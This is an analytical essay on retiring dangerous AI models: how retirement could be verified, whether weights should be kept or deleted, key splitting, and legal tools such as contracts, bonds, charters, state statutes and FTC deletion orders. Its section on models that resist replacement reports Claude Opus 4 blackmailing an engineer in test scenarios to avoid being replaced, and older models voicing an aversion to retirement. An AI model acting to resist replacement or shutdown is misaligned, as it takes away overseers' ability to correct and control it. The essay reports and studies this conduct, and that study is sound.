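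Researchers have since begun to test the technical methods on real equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip as it did training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the chip did bursts of training while supposedly only serving a model. This is a realistic kind of cheating, but telling training from inference is a different task from telling a retired model from its approved replacement. Both models would be doing inference, and their patterns of power use might be very similar.

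Scher and Thiergart expect outside measurements to be unreliable if inspectors know little about the site. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so they can record what approved work looks like and investigate when the measurements change. But a developer that updates its software every week would set off many false alarms.

### Who needs how much proof

A customer mainly needs to know that the service it pays for no longer uses the old model, and that the developer has erased any version trained on the customer's data. A contract, certificates for the relevant systems and an independent audit would usually be enough. The customer can also ask the service the same test questions before and after the change. This might show whether the public model is different, but not whether the developer still uses the old one internally.

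A regulator needs good evidence about the whole company. The most practical combination would be an inventory, encrypted storage, purchase records, witnessed destruction of drives, and interviews with the people who handled backups. The inventory has to happen as soon as the transition begins, because staff could make an unrecorded copy during the ninety days of continued use. A regulator could reasonably accept this evidence, even though a hidden drive might still exist, if it can keep checking for signs that the company is using the model.

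A rival state would want assurance that no copy survives anywhere in the developer's country, and would suspect the government there of helping to hide one. No available method can provide that assurance, so the rival would probably have to assume that a copy exists and ask for monitoring of what the country's data centres run, while offering the same in return. A developer could allow such monitoring in its own buildings, but it can't promise access to a military data centre.

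## Should a retired dangerous model be deleted or kept?

From 4 November 2025 to 24 February 2026, Anthropic had two promises in force that could have conflicted. In section 6.2 of its 2025 scaling policy, it promised to delete the weights of any model it could not secure against theft. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised, with no exception for dangerous models, to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it went on to use significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

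In most cases Anthropic could have kept both promises. Deletion was a last resort, and the company would first have tried other measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, which would have both secured and preserved them. It could also have deleted a model it had never released or used much, because the pledge did not cover such models. The promises would have conflicted only if Anthropic had released a model and then found that even an isolated network could not protect it. Anthropic would then have had to break one of them, and neither document specified which. Such a conflict was unlikely, because one offline copy is much easier to protect than copies on hundreds of servers.

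Anthropic ended the conflict in February 2026 by dropping section 6.2, but its preservation pledge remains. According to The Decoder, Anthropic repeated the pledge in the constitution that describes the character it wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of current and retired models that now includes Claude Fable 5.2, also cites it. The pledge also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily itself. That part may soon matter more, since Scripps News reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

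### Reasons to keep the weights

Keeping a retired model lets researchers compare it with new ones. If the model is dangerous, they could also look for the training data that produced the dangerous ability, or test new filters on the model that made them necessary. This reason for keeping it is weaker if the developer's next model has the same ability, because researchers can study that one instead.

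The weights may also be evidence. If the police found that someone who released a pathogen had used the model from the invented case, chat logs would show what the model answered, provided the company had kept them. But investigators would need the weights to test whether the model would give a stranger the same help, or whether the company had understated the danger. People who sue a developer over a death, as some have over GPT-4o, might want similar tests.

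In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it for destroying any. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty to keep new logs lasted until September. The order did not cover weights, but a court could order a developer to keep those for similar reasons, even if the developer had promised to delete the model by a set date.

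Keeping the weights also lets a developer restore the model in a day if the testers turn out to be wrong, instead of paying to train it again. Anthropic gives a version of this reason, writing that it wants to avoid irreversibly closing doors. The argument is strong when a developer retires a model because it cannot rule out danger, and weak when testers have firm evidence that the model is dangerous.

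Storing a retired model costs very little. *Model weight preservation*, a 2026 essay on the moral standing of AI systems, gives estimates of less than $100 a year for one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimates came from three AI models, but even if they are a hundred times too low, storage would cost less than $10,000 a year, which is too little to justify deleting a model.

Users' attachment to a dangerous model is a poor reason to keep it, since they couldn't use it in a locked archive. Attachment can also make a retirement less complete. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process under Anthropic's new commitments, but paying subscribers can still use it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, software developers can also apply for access, which the company intends to grant liberally. It chose Opus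 3 for continued access partly because many users and employees were fond of it.

Anthropic also interviewed Opus 3 about its retirement. The model's answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a newsletter and planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months, with staff reviewing but not editing them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. This is not worrying for a model from March 2024, but users and staff could feel the same affection for a dangerous model that a developer needs to retire.

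### Models that resist replacement

Anthropic's least familiar safety reason for keeping weights comes from tests of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In fictional scenarios, the model argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. According to Anthropic, it strongly preferred ethical means but took harmful actions when the test left no other option.

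In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It could accept its replacement or try blackmail. It threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. This is good evidence that a model can act against its operators to avoid replacement, but much weaker evidence of how often one would do so in actual use, because the testers had deliberately removed the ordinary choices.

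Anthropic thinks models may find retirement less concerning if their weights are kept, but it reported no test of whether its pledge to keep them has that effect. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects future models to know how developers treated earlier ones and to behave accordingly, so a record of good treatment could make them more cooperative.

A transition commitment makes this problem worse than ordinary retirement does, because the developer would announce a deletion date while the model was still running, possibly inside the company's own systems. A developer that plans to delete the model should end internal use early and make sure the model cannot access its own weights.

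In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects this reasoning and argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed it. That is a good argument against releasing such a model, but it doesn't help a developer that has already released one.

Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired and that newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Training could be a simpler explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them. If training does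 explain the change, a calm retirement interview is weak evidence of what a model would do if it found out that its developer was about to delete it.

### Would preservation benefit the model?

Anthropic also wants to allow for the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative of its reasons. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fully supports archiving weights but dismisses model welfare as "bizarre science fiction".

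*Model weight preservation* treats model welfare as a serious concern but gives reasons to doubt that storing a model's weights would protect it. If a model had a mind, that mind might belong to a particular piece of hardware running the weights, or to a single conversation, which can move between machines. Storing the weights would preserve neither. The essay compares the stored file to a person's DNA. If someone stored your DNA after your death and used it to create people who lived happy lives, you would not have survived as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for harm done to you.

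One objection to comparing stored weights with DNA is that weights contain a model's psychology, while DNA does not contain a person's. The essay argues that even an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not let you survive your own death. It also considers the view that a mind could survive through copies made from it, in which case a stored file might save the first running copy of the model but not the many others. Saving all the hardware would cost roughly a million to a hundred million times as much as saving one file.

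If models find this reasoning convincing, a promise to keep their weights will not reassure them either, and the safety benefit will shrink along with the welfare benefit. The essay nevertheless welcomes Anthropic's pledge as a precedent for considering AI interests and avoiding irreversible acts. It also suggests that a pledge with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. Such an exception seems right for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, since the benefit to the model is so uncertain.

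### Reasons to delete the weights

Häggström agrees that there is a considerable case for preservation, but thinks Anthropic neglected the main argument against it. If Anthropic learned after release that a model had extreme abilities in biological weapons, hacking or improving itself, keeping its weights could be "unacceptably reckless", because someone might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should then break its pledge to preserve weights, and that it should not have made the pledge if such a situation is plausible. The objection defeats an unconditional pledge, but not one with an exception for dangerous models.

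Small risks of theft add up when a promise to keep a model has no end date. If thieves have a 1 percent chance of success each year, they have about a 10 percent chance over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. But the harm from a theft falls over time, as training gets cheaper and other people can build the same ability. Most of the extra danger from an archive therefore comes in its first few years, when security has to be strongest. Anthropic recommends that a model that can replace the world's scarce weapons experts be secure enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal it, but it does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what other developers do.

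A developer that keeps the weights can also reverse the retirement. In the invented case, putting the model back on sale for one week would bring in $35 million. Governments may also press a developer to bring a model back. On 24 February 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of that week to relax its usage policies in a dispute over military use of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. That dispute concerned models in service, but a government could press just as hard for a retired one, and a company that had deleted the weights could not comply quickly.

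The weights may also outlast the managers who made the promise. A buyer of the company might see a retired model as a product it had paid for. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be among the most valuable assets, and those running the sale would have to raise money for creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, it held the data of about 15 million customers, and a court approved the sale of the business for $305 million. The buyer, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to honour the existing privacy policy, but customers had not chosen the buyer.

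Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz suggests having others commit to take over the weights and keep them until someone can safely release them. A dangerous model may never be safe to release, so whoever takes it over would also need instructions on when to destroy it.

### Who could bring the model back?

If a developer keeps one encrypted copy in a locked vault and stores the key elsewhere, the developer or a new owner could still have the model running again within about a day.

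Splitting the key takes that power away from any one organisation. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number so that a chosen number of people can recover it together and any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Each holder gets one of the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line, which crosses *x* = 0 at 7. With only one point, a line can be drawn to any possible secret. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders, the developer uses a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line.

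Suppose five people each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three can recover it. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three will is just under 1 percent. The chance of losing the key through accidents falls in the same way. But the risks are independent only if the holders belong to different organisations and countries, since one government could order all its citizens to hand over their shares. The protection is also much weaker after the first use, because whoever reassembles the key or decrypts the weights can copy what they recover.

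A split key makes later deletion simple. Three of the five holders could destroy their shares on a date set in advance, and the other two could then never recover the key. A reader of Häggström's essay proposed something similar, in which researchers would study the dangerous model in an isolated facility until its permanent deletion.

The developer could instead give the weights to a third party. Software escrow companies already hold source code in case a supplier fails, but a dangerous model would need a much more secure custodian, perhaps a national laboratory. A custodian with its own chips could run the model for approved researchers or court experts without letting them copy it. But the custodian would be a new target for thieves, and a government laboratory might use the model to develop weapons or hack. Temporary custody can also easily become permanent, as it has with the smallpox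 stocks.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| End state | Who could bring the model back | How fast | Danger it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Anyone able to train it again | Months | One stolen copy could lead to a catastrophe, as with biological weapons |
| Encrypted offline archive | The developer or a new owner | About a day | The danger should pass, as when companies are fixing the software flaws a model can find |
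| Split key | Any three of five holders, with the encrypted file | Days to weeks | The developer may be tempted or forced to use the model again |
| Third-party custody | The custodian, or a government with power over it | Hours to weeks, depending on its rules | Researchers or courts need to study how the model misbehaved |

In the invented case, where the finding about biological weapons is firm, deletion is the best choice for the developer. Records of the tests would preserve much of the evidence, and the research value of the weights probably does not justify the risk of theft. If the finding were doubtful or a lawsuit were pending, the developer could encrypt one copy, give shares of the key to outsiders and delete all other copies. The holders would destroy their shares on a fixed date unless a court ordered them to wait. Anthropic could use the same arrangement for a model it has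 released, but it would break its preservation pledge when the holders destroyed their shares.

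## Can a developer bind itself in law?

A developer can make a legally binding promise to retire a model, but most legal forms let the developer, or someone else who profits from the model, postpone the date. Suppose the developer in the invented case promises to end public access by day 90, and the model is still on sale on day 91. The promise then matters only if the developer has not already changed the date, someone has the right to sue, and a judge can order something that costs the developer more than giving up $5 million a day.

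### A published policy

The easiest option is to publish the promise on the company's website. Nobody gives anything in return, so there is normally no contract. Breaking the promise is not unlawful in itself, but it can be if it deceives people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. Deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

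A hospital that chose the developer because of its safety promises would have a plausible complaint if the developer failed to withdraw a model as promised. Most customers would not, because they would keep access to the model they paid for. The people a biological weapon would harm most may never have been customers.

Customers can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice, and some of its settlements have made companies delete models. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. A developer that misses its first retirement date would therefore risk a long investigation and an order about its future conduct, but could keep earning money from the model in the meantime.

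The developer can also publish a new policy before day 90. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and as "a living document", so readers could hardly claim they expected it never to change. The FTC has set some limits on such changes. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then applied a looser privacy policy to information it already held. The company settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A developer that moved a retirement date might face a similar argument from customers who had signed up under the old date, but Gateway's customers had handed over personal information they could not take back.

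Claims that the White House accord of September 2026 has some legal force rest on the same power. The accord sets no penalties of its own, as Outlook India reported, but the companies made their commitments in public, so the FTC could treat a broken one as deception. Lawyers made this argument about an earlier set of White House commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies it to the new accord, but notes that nobody has settled whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, whether the government could impose more than fines, or who decides whether a company's controls are "robust".

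The argument is sound but narrow. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an outside auditor, the FTC would have a straightforward case. But the accord sets no date for withdrawing a model, so the FTC would have no retirement promise to enforce. The agency is also concentrating on a different issue, AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed purposes. It proposed a policy on this in July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

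Investors can sue over misleading statements too, but they have to show a loss. A developer that keeps selling a model past its retirement date earns more, so shareholders would lose money only if the broken promise hurt the share price. They would also have trouble proving deception if the company had originally meant to keep the promise. Even a successful suit would normally end in a payment to shareholders, but the model could stay on sale.

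### A contract

A contract gives a specific person or organisation the right to sue if the developer breaks its promise. In English and American law, each side normally has to give something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration. In exchange for the developer's promise, a cloud company could offer cheaper computing, an insurer could lower its premiums, a government could place a large order, or a safety charity could pay a token sum.

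The parties to a contract can change or cancel it whenever they all agree, so the developer's choice of partner matters. A customer that relies on the model would gladly accept a ninety-day delay. A charity would gain nothing from a delay, unless it depended on the developer's donations. The developer could sign with several partners and require all of them to approve any change. Rival developers would monitor the deadline most closely, but agreements between competitors raise problems under competition law.

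Members of the public usually can't enforce someone else's contract. American courts let an outsider sue only if the contract was meant to benefit that outsider, and English law has a similar rule. The developer and its partner could therefore name, say, three public health organisations that may enforce the date. Once those organisations have accepted the right, the original parties generally can't cancel it without their consent.

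OpenAI made promises of roughly this kind in 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its conversion into a more conventional company. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. A government could ask for a retirement date in the same way when a developer needs its approval for a merger or restructuring.

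#### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the most developed legal analysis of an advance promise by an AI company. It proposes that developers promise now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If a company earned $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion for that year.

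Directors have to act in the company's interests, so shareholders might object to such a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts defer to directors' business judgment and assess a decision by what the directors knew at the time. If a company has only a 1 percent chance of making such profits, decades from now, the promise costs little when the directors sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. Nobody could have called the options excessive then, though Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax.

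This reasoning favours signing a transition commitment early. Suppose that before release the developer sees a 5 percent chance that testers will find its model dangerous, and expects retirement to cost a year's revenue, about $1.8 billion. The expected cost is then about $91 million. Once testers have found the model dangerous, the cost is the full $1.8 billion. Directors who signed at that point could no longer argue that the promise was cheap. They would have to argue that a company that knowingly sells help with biological weapons risks ruinous lawsuits, though that defence would probably succeed.

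The two promises also fall due in different financial circumstances. A company pays under the Windfall Clause only when it is extraordinarily rich, whereas a developer has to retire a model just as it loses its main source of income. The developer will therefore try hardest to avoid keeping its promise at the moment it falls due.

#### What a court would order

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which compensate the other side for its loss. A safety charity loses no money when a model stays on sale, so it might win almost nothing. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay on English law, explains how weak remedies can make it profitable to break a promise. In its hypothetical example, a year's delay brings in about $1.8 billion. A developer that sees a 50 percent chance of losing in court would expect to profit from the delay unless the damages would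 be more than $3.6 billion.

The contract could fix the damages in advance, but courts refuse to enforce sums they regard as penalties. American courts traditionally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss, which is a difficult test for a charity that has lost nothing. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. The overstay had cost the operator nothing, but the court held that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. A charity that works to prevent pandemics could make a similar argument. The essay still predicts that English judges would be suspicious of a clause that exposes a developer to billions in damages.

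An order to stop running the model would be more useful. A retirement promise provides a stronger case for such an order than the Windfall Clause does. The clause is a promise to pay money, so a court might decide that damages are enough, whereas damages are a poor substitute for withdrawing a dangerous model. Judges also find it easier to forbid an activity than to supervise a task. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the court could not make an opera singer perform for the theatre that had hired her, but it did forbid her to sing for a rival. American judges would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A hospital's dependence on the model would count against an immediate shutdown, and the testers' finding would count in favour of one.

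The essay describes two limits that English law places on such orders, both of which a developer could exploit. Courts will not order someone to carry out a promise that the other side gave nothing for, so the charity should pay something. Nor will they force a company to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A developer could sell a year's access on day 80 and then argue that withdrawing the model would wrong the buyer. To prevent this, every customer contract would have to let the developer withdraw the model early.

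O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would find loopholes or ignore their obligations. A developer that had promised to retire a model might retrain it slightly and rename it, or transfer it to a sister company. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an essay on the Windfall Clause in English law, recommends that a contract state its purpose and require good faith, which makes such evasion easier to challenge. A contract to retire a model should also cover any model derived from it.

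The parties could still argue for months about whether the model was dangerous, and each month would bring the developer $150 million. They could shorten the delay by naming experts in advance and agreeing to accept their decision, which English courts rarely set aside. But the developer would probably press for experts who doubt that AI is dangerous.

### Charters, benefit status and trusts

A promise in a company's charter, its founding legal document, binds the board directly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board manages the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise, as a judge explained in the 2024 case *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension*. A developer's charter could therefore require the board to end public access to a model within ninety days of a specified finding.

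If a developer wrote a model's retirement date into its corporate charter, shareholders could ask a court to stop the board from violating it, but customers and neighbours could not. Shareholders could also vote to remove the requirement. In Delaware, the board proposes a charter amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The shareholders voting on a later date would profit from the delay. To guard against this, the developer could give a charity a special share and require its holder's consent to any change in the retirement rule.

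The developer would have to write the rule into the charter in full. In *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company could not limit its board's powers by having the charter refer to a private agreement, because the parties to that agreement could have changed it without the other shareholders' vote. A charter that told the board to follow "the company's safety framework, as amended" could face the same objection, since the board could rewrite its own limits.

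Public benefit status binds a developer much less. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. They can still decide that keeping a model on sale for a few more months serves the public. In Delaware, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors strike this balance. For an unlisted company the minimum is 2 percent, which would be $10 billion of stock if the company were worth $500 billion. A majority of shareholders can also vote to end the status. Elon Musk's xAI, incorporated in Nevada, gave up its benefit status in 2024.

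Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If Anthropic wrote a model's retirement date into its scaling policy, the board would have to consult the trustees before delaying it, but the trustees could not veto the delay. They could later replace directors, but by then the model might have been on sale for months past its retirement date.

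At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay and that the company had not resisted. This is some evidence that an internal body can hold back a product, though a company can accept a delay more easily than a withdrawal. Not For Private Gain points out that Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, and found no sign that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover a model already on sale.

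A developer could use a trust more strictly by assigning its rights in the model's weights to independent trustees before release. The trustees would license the model back to the developer until ninety days after a trigger occurred. If the developer kept using the model after that, the trustees could sue it for using their property without permission. If the trust were irrevocable, the developer could not change its terms alone. Lenders and investors would probably resist giving up the company's most valuable asset. The law on who owns model weights, and in what sense, is also unsettled.

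### Money the developer would lose

With a bond, the developer puts up money in advance and loses it if the model is still on sale after day 90. It could deposit cash with a neutral holder (an escrow agent) or pay a bank to guarantee the sum. The bank would pay out when it received a specified document, such as an auditor's signed statement that the model was still answering customers on day 91. Nobody would have to prove a loss or force the developer to pay.

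American coal companies have worked under a similar system since 1977. Before a company starts to dig, it must guarantee the cost of restoring the land, and regulators release the guarantee in stages as the company restores it. The system was weakest where states accepted a company's own promise to pay instead of money from outside the company. Several of the largest coal producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding. A developer's bond should therefore consist of cash or a bank's guarantee, because a company that has just lost its main product may not be able to pay.

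A developer that has already forfeited a single lump sum has no further reason to stop. A daily charge avoids this problem. A charge of $6 million for each late day would exceed the $5 million a day the model brings in, and a deposit of $2.2 billion would cover a year of charges. If the company could have earned 3 percentage points more on that money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it about $66 million a year, or thirteen days' revenue. A smaller charge might be enough, because part of the revenue pays for chips and electricity. But a developer might also accept a daily loss for a while to keep its customers from moving to a rival.

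The developer could try to recover the money by arguing that the forfeit was a penalty, or by persuading the escrow agent to release it. The agreement should therefore allow release only when an auditor confirms the retirement. The auditor should also be independent of whoever receives the forfeited money, because a charity that stood to gain $6 million a day would have a reason to allege a breach. Even a well-designed bond only makes delay expensive, and someone would still need a contract or a statute to get a court order that stops the model.

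### Statutes that enforce a developer's own framework

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks. California's SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

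A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty to comply and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it rules out private lawsuits (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The earlier version allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

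Neither law requires a framework to contain a retirement date, but a developer that includes one is legally bound to meet it for as long as the date remains in the framework.

#### Missing the date

Suppose the framework still sets a deadline of day 90, but the developer sells the model until day 120. The developer has broken both laws, but it is unclear under either law whether the thirty late days count as one violation or thirty. The table compares the maximum penalties under each reading with $150 million in revenue.

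| How a court counts the thirty days | California | New York | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| A violation each day | $30 million | $88 million | $118 million |
| A violation each day, at New York's original rates | $30 million | $880 million | $910 million |

Even if a court treated each day of delay as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the penalties would total less than the revenue, though they might exceed the profit. New York's original penalty rates would have made the delay clearly unprofitable.

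The penalty sections do not mention an order to withdraw the model. California's attorney general might get one under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. No court appears to have ruled on this.

A dispute in early 2026 suggests that vague wording would be a bigger obstacle for enforcers than arithmetic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The meaning of "no customer can use the model after 1 June" would be harder for a developer to dispute.

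#### Moving the date

Both laws let the developer amend its framework at any time, so it could change day 90 to day 180 before the deadline arrives. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law does not define a material change, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, but doubling the time allowed would surely be one. Neither law requires a good justification or anyone's approval, so "Our customers need more time" would apparently be enough.

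A developer could even use the 30 days to hide the change until after the original deadline. If it amended its framework on day 89, it could keep selling the model and publish the new date on day 119. An attorney general could argue that the developer was bound by the version on its website, or that leaving the old date there was misleading. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The case would be clearest if the developer publicly repeated the old date after deciding to abandon it. Even then, the maximum penalty in California would be less than five hours' revenue.

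A developer can also leave the date out of the document that the laws cover. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development at the critical level. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy. An attorney general might argue that the voluntary policies are frameworks too, since the legal definition is broad. The companies would reply that they had clearly identified the documents they meant to be bound by.

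Outsiders might not know that the transition period had begun. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires actual harm, so a finding by testers that a model could help build a weapon would not normally qualify. Even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorney general could still learn of such a finding from employees who assess these risks, since they have some legal protection if they report a substantial danger to the authorities.

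SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a Defense Department contract required the developer to keep the model available for two years, the developer could argue that California could not enforce the retirement date for that service.

The laws may become stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53 (Fortune, 2026), although one expert suggested that tougher rules could also protect the company from competitors. In September, the governor signed two bills on outside audits and assessments of AI systems (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Better audits could help prove that a developer missed a date, but stopping developers from moving dates would require a different rule, such as one that keeps the old date in force until a regulator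 approves the new one.

### Can directors tie their successors' hands?

A developer's lawyers might object that today's directors have no right to decide what a future board may do with the company's main product, and Delaware law gives them some support. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down a takeover defence that would have stopped newly elected directors from using one of their powers for six months. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension*, the judge rejected an agreement that required an investment bank to get its founder's approval for many kinds of decision, because it took too much authority from the board without putting the limits in the charter.

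Companies routinely make agreements that bind future directors, such as twenty-year leases, exclusive licences and thirty-year bonds that restrict later borrowing. When new directors take over, the company must still perform these contracts or pay for the breach. Courts accept this because the company received something in return and the board still runs the rest of the business. A promise to withdraw one model on a set date, in exchange for cheaper insurance or a large government order, looks much more like a lease than like a founder's general veto.

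Delaware's legislature weakened the objection further in 2024, a few months after the investment bank ruling, by expressly allowing companies to sign contracts with shareholders that restrict what the company may do or require someone else's approval before it acts. A developer could therefore sell a few shares to a safety charity and promise the charity that it would retire the model on time.

The objection is much stronger against a promise never to change a safety policy. Such a promise would cover models and dangers that nobody has yet seen, and later directors might have to follow a rule that had stopped making sense. Anthropic, for example, had to keep rewording its threshold for AI research. A board could reasonably refuse to freeze its safety policy and still sign a contract to take one named model off sale by 1 June.

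## Can a government order a model withdrawn or deleted?

Governments can order a company to delete a model by a fixed date, but so far they have done so only with small, specialised models. Since 2019 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies destroy algorithms they had built on data they wrongly obtained or used. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models in the EU, but it has not yet used that power.

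### Four orders to destroy algorithms

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, profiled American voters using data that a quiz app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. The company was already bankrupt when the FTC brought its case, and it did not contest it. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and anything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". Two men involved, Alexander Nix and Aleksandr Kogan, accepted similar requirements in settlements, according to the FTC's opinion.

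The other three companies settled. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and the FTC alleged that it had misled them about this. According to the Justice Department, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children as young as eight through its Kurbo diet app without their parents' consent, and paid a $1.5 million penalty. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to accuse innocent customers. The terms are in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Everalbum and *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) for Rite Aid.

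| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any algorithm derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement within 30 days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Any model developed even partly with users' face data | 90 days | Sworn statement within the same 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Any model developed even partly with the children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement within the same 90 days |
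| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' photos and videos from its face recognition systems, and any model derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement within the same 45 days |

Because these orders include the words "in whole or in part", a company can't keep a model by mixing in other data. An order against a dangerous model could use similar wording to cover fine-tuned and distilled versions.

Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every third party, apart from governments, that had received the images or models, tell each one to delete them, and ask for written confirmation. It then had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC. A developer could do the same with its cloud partners, though Rite Aid did not have to make anyone comply.

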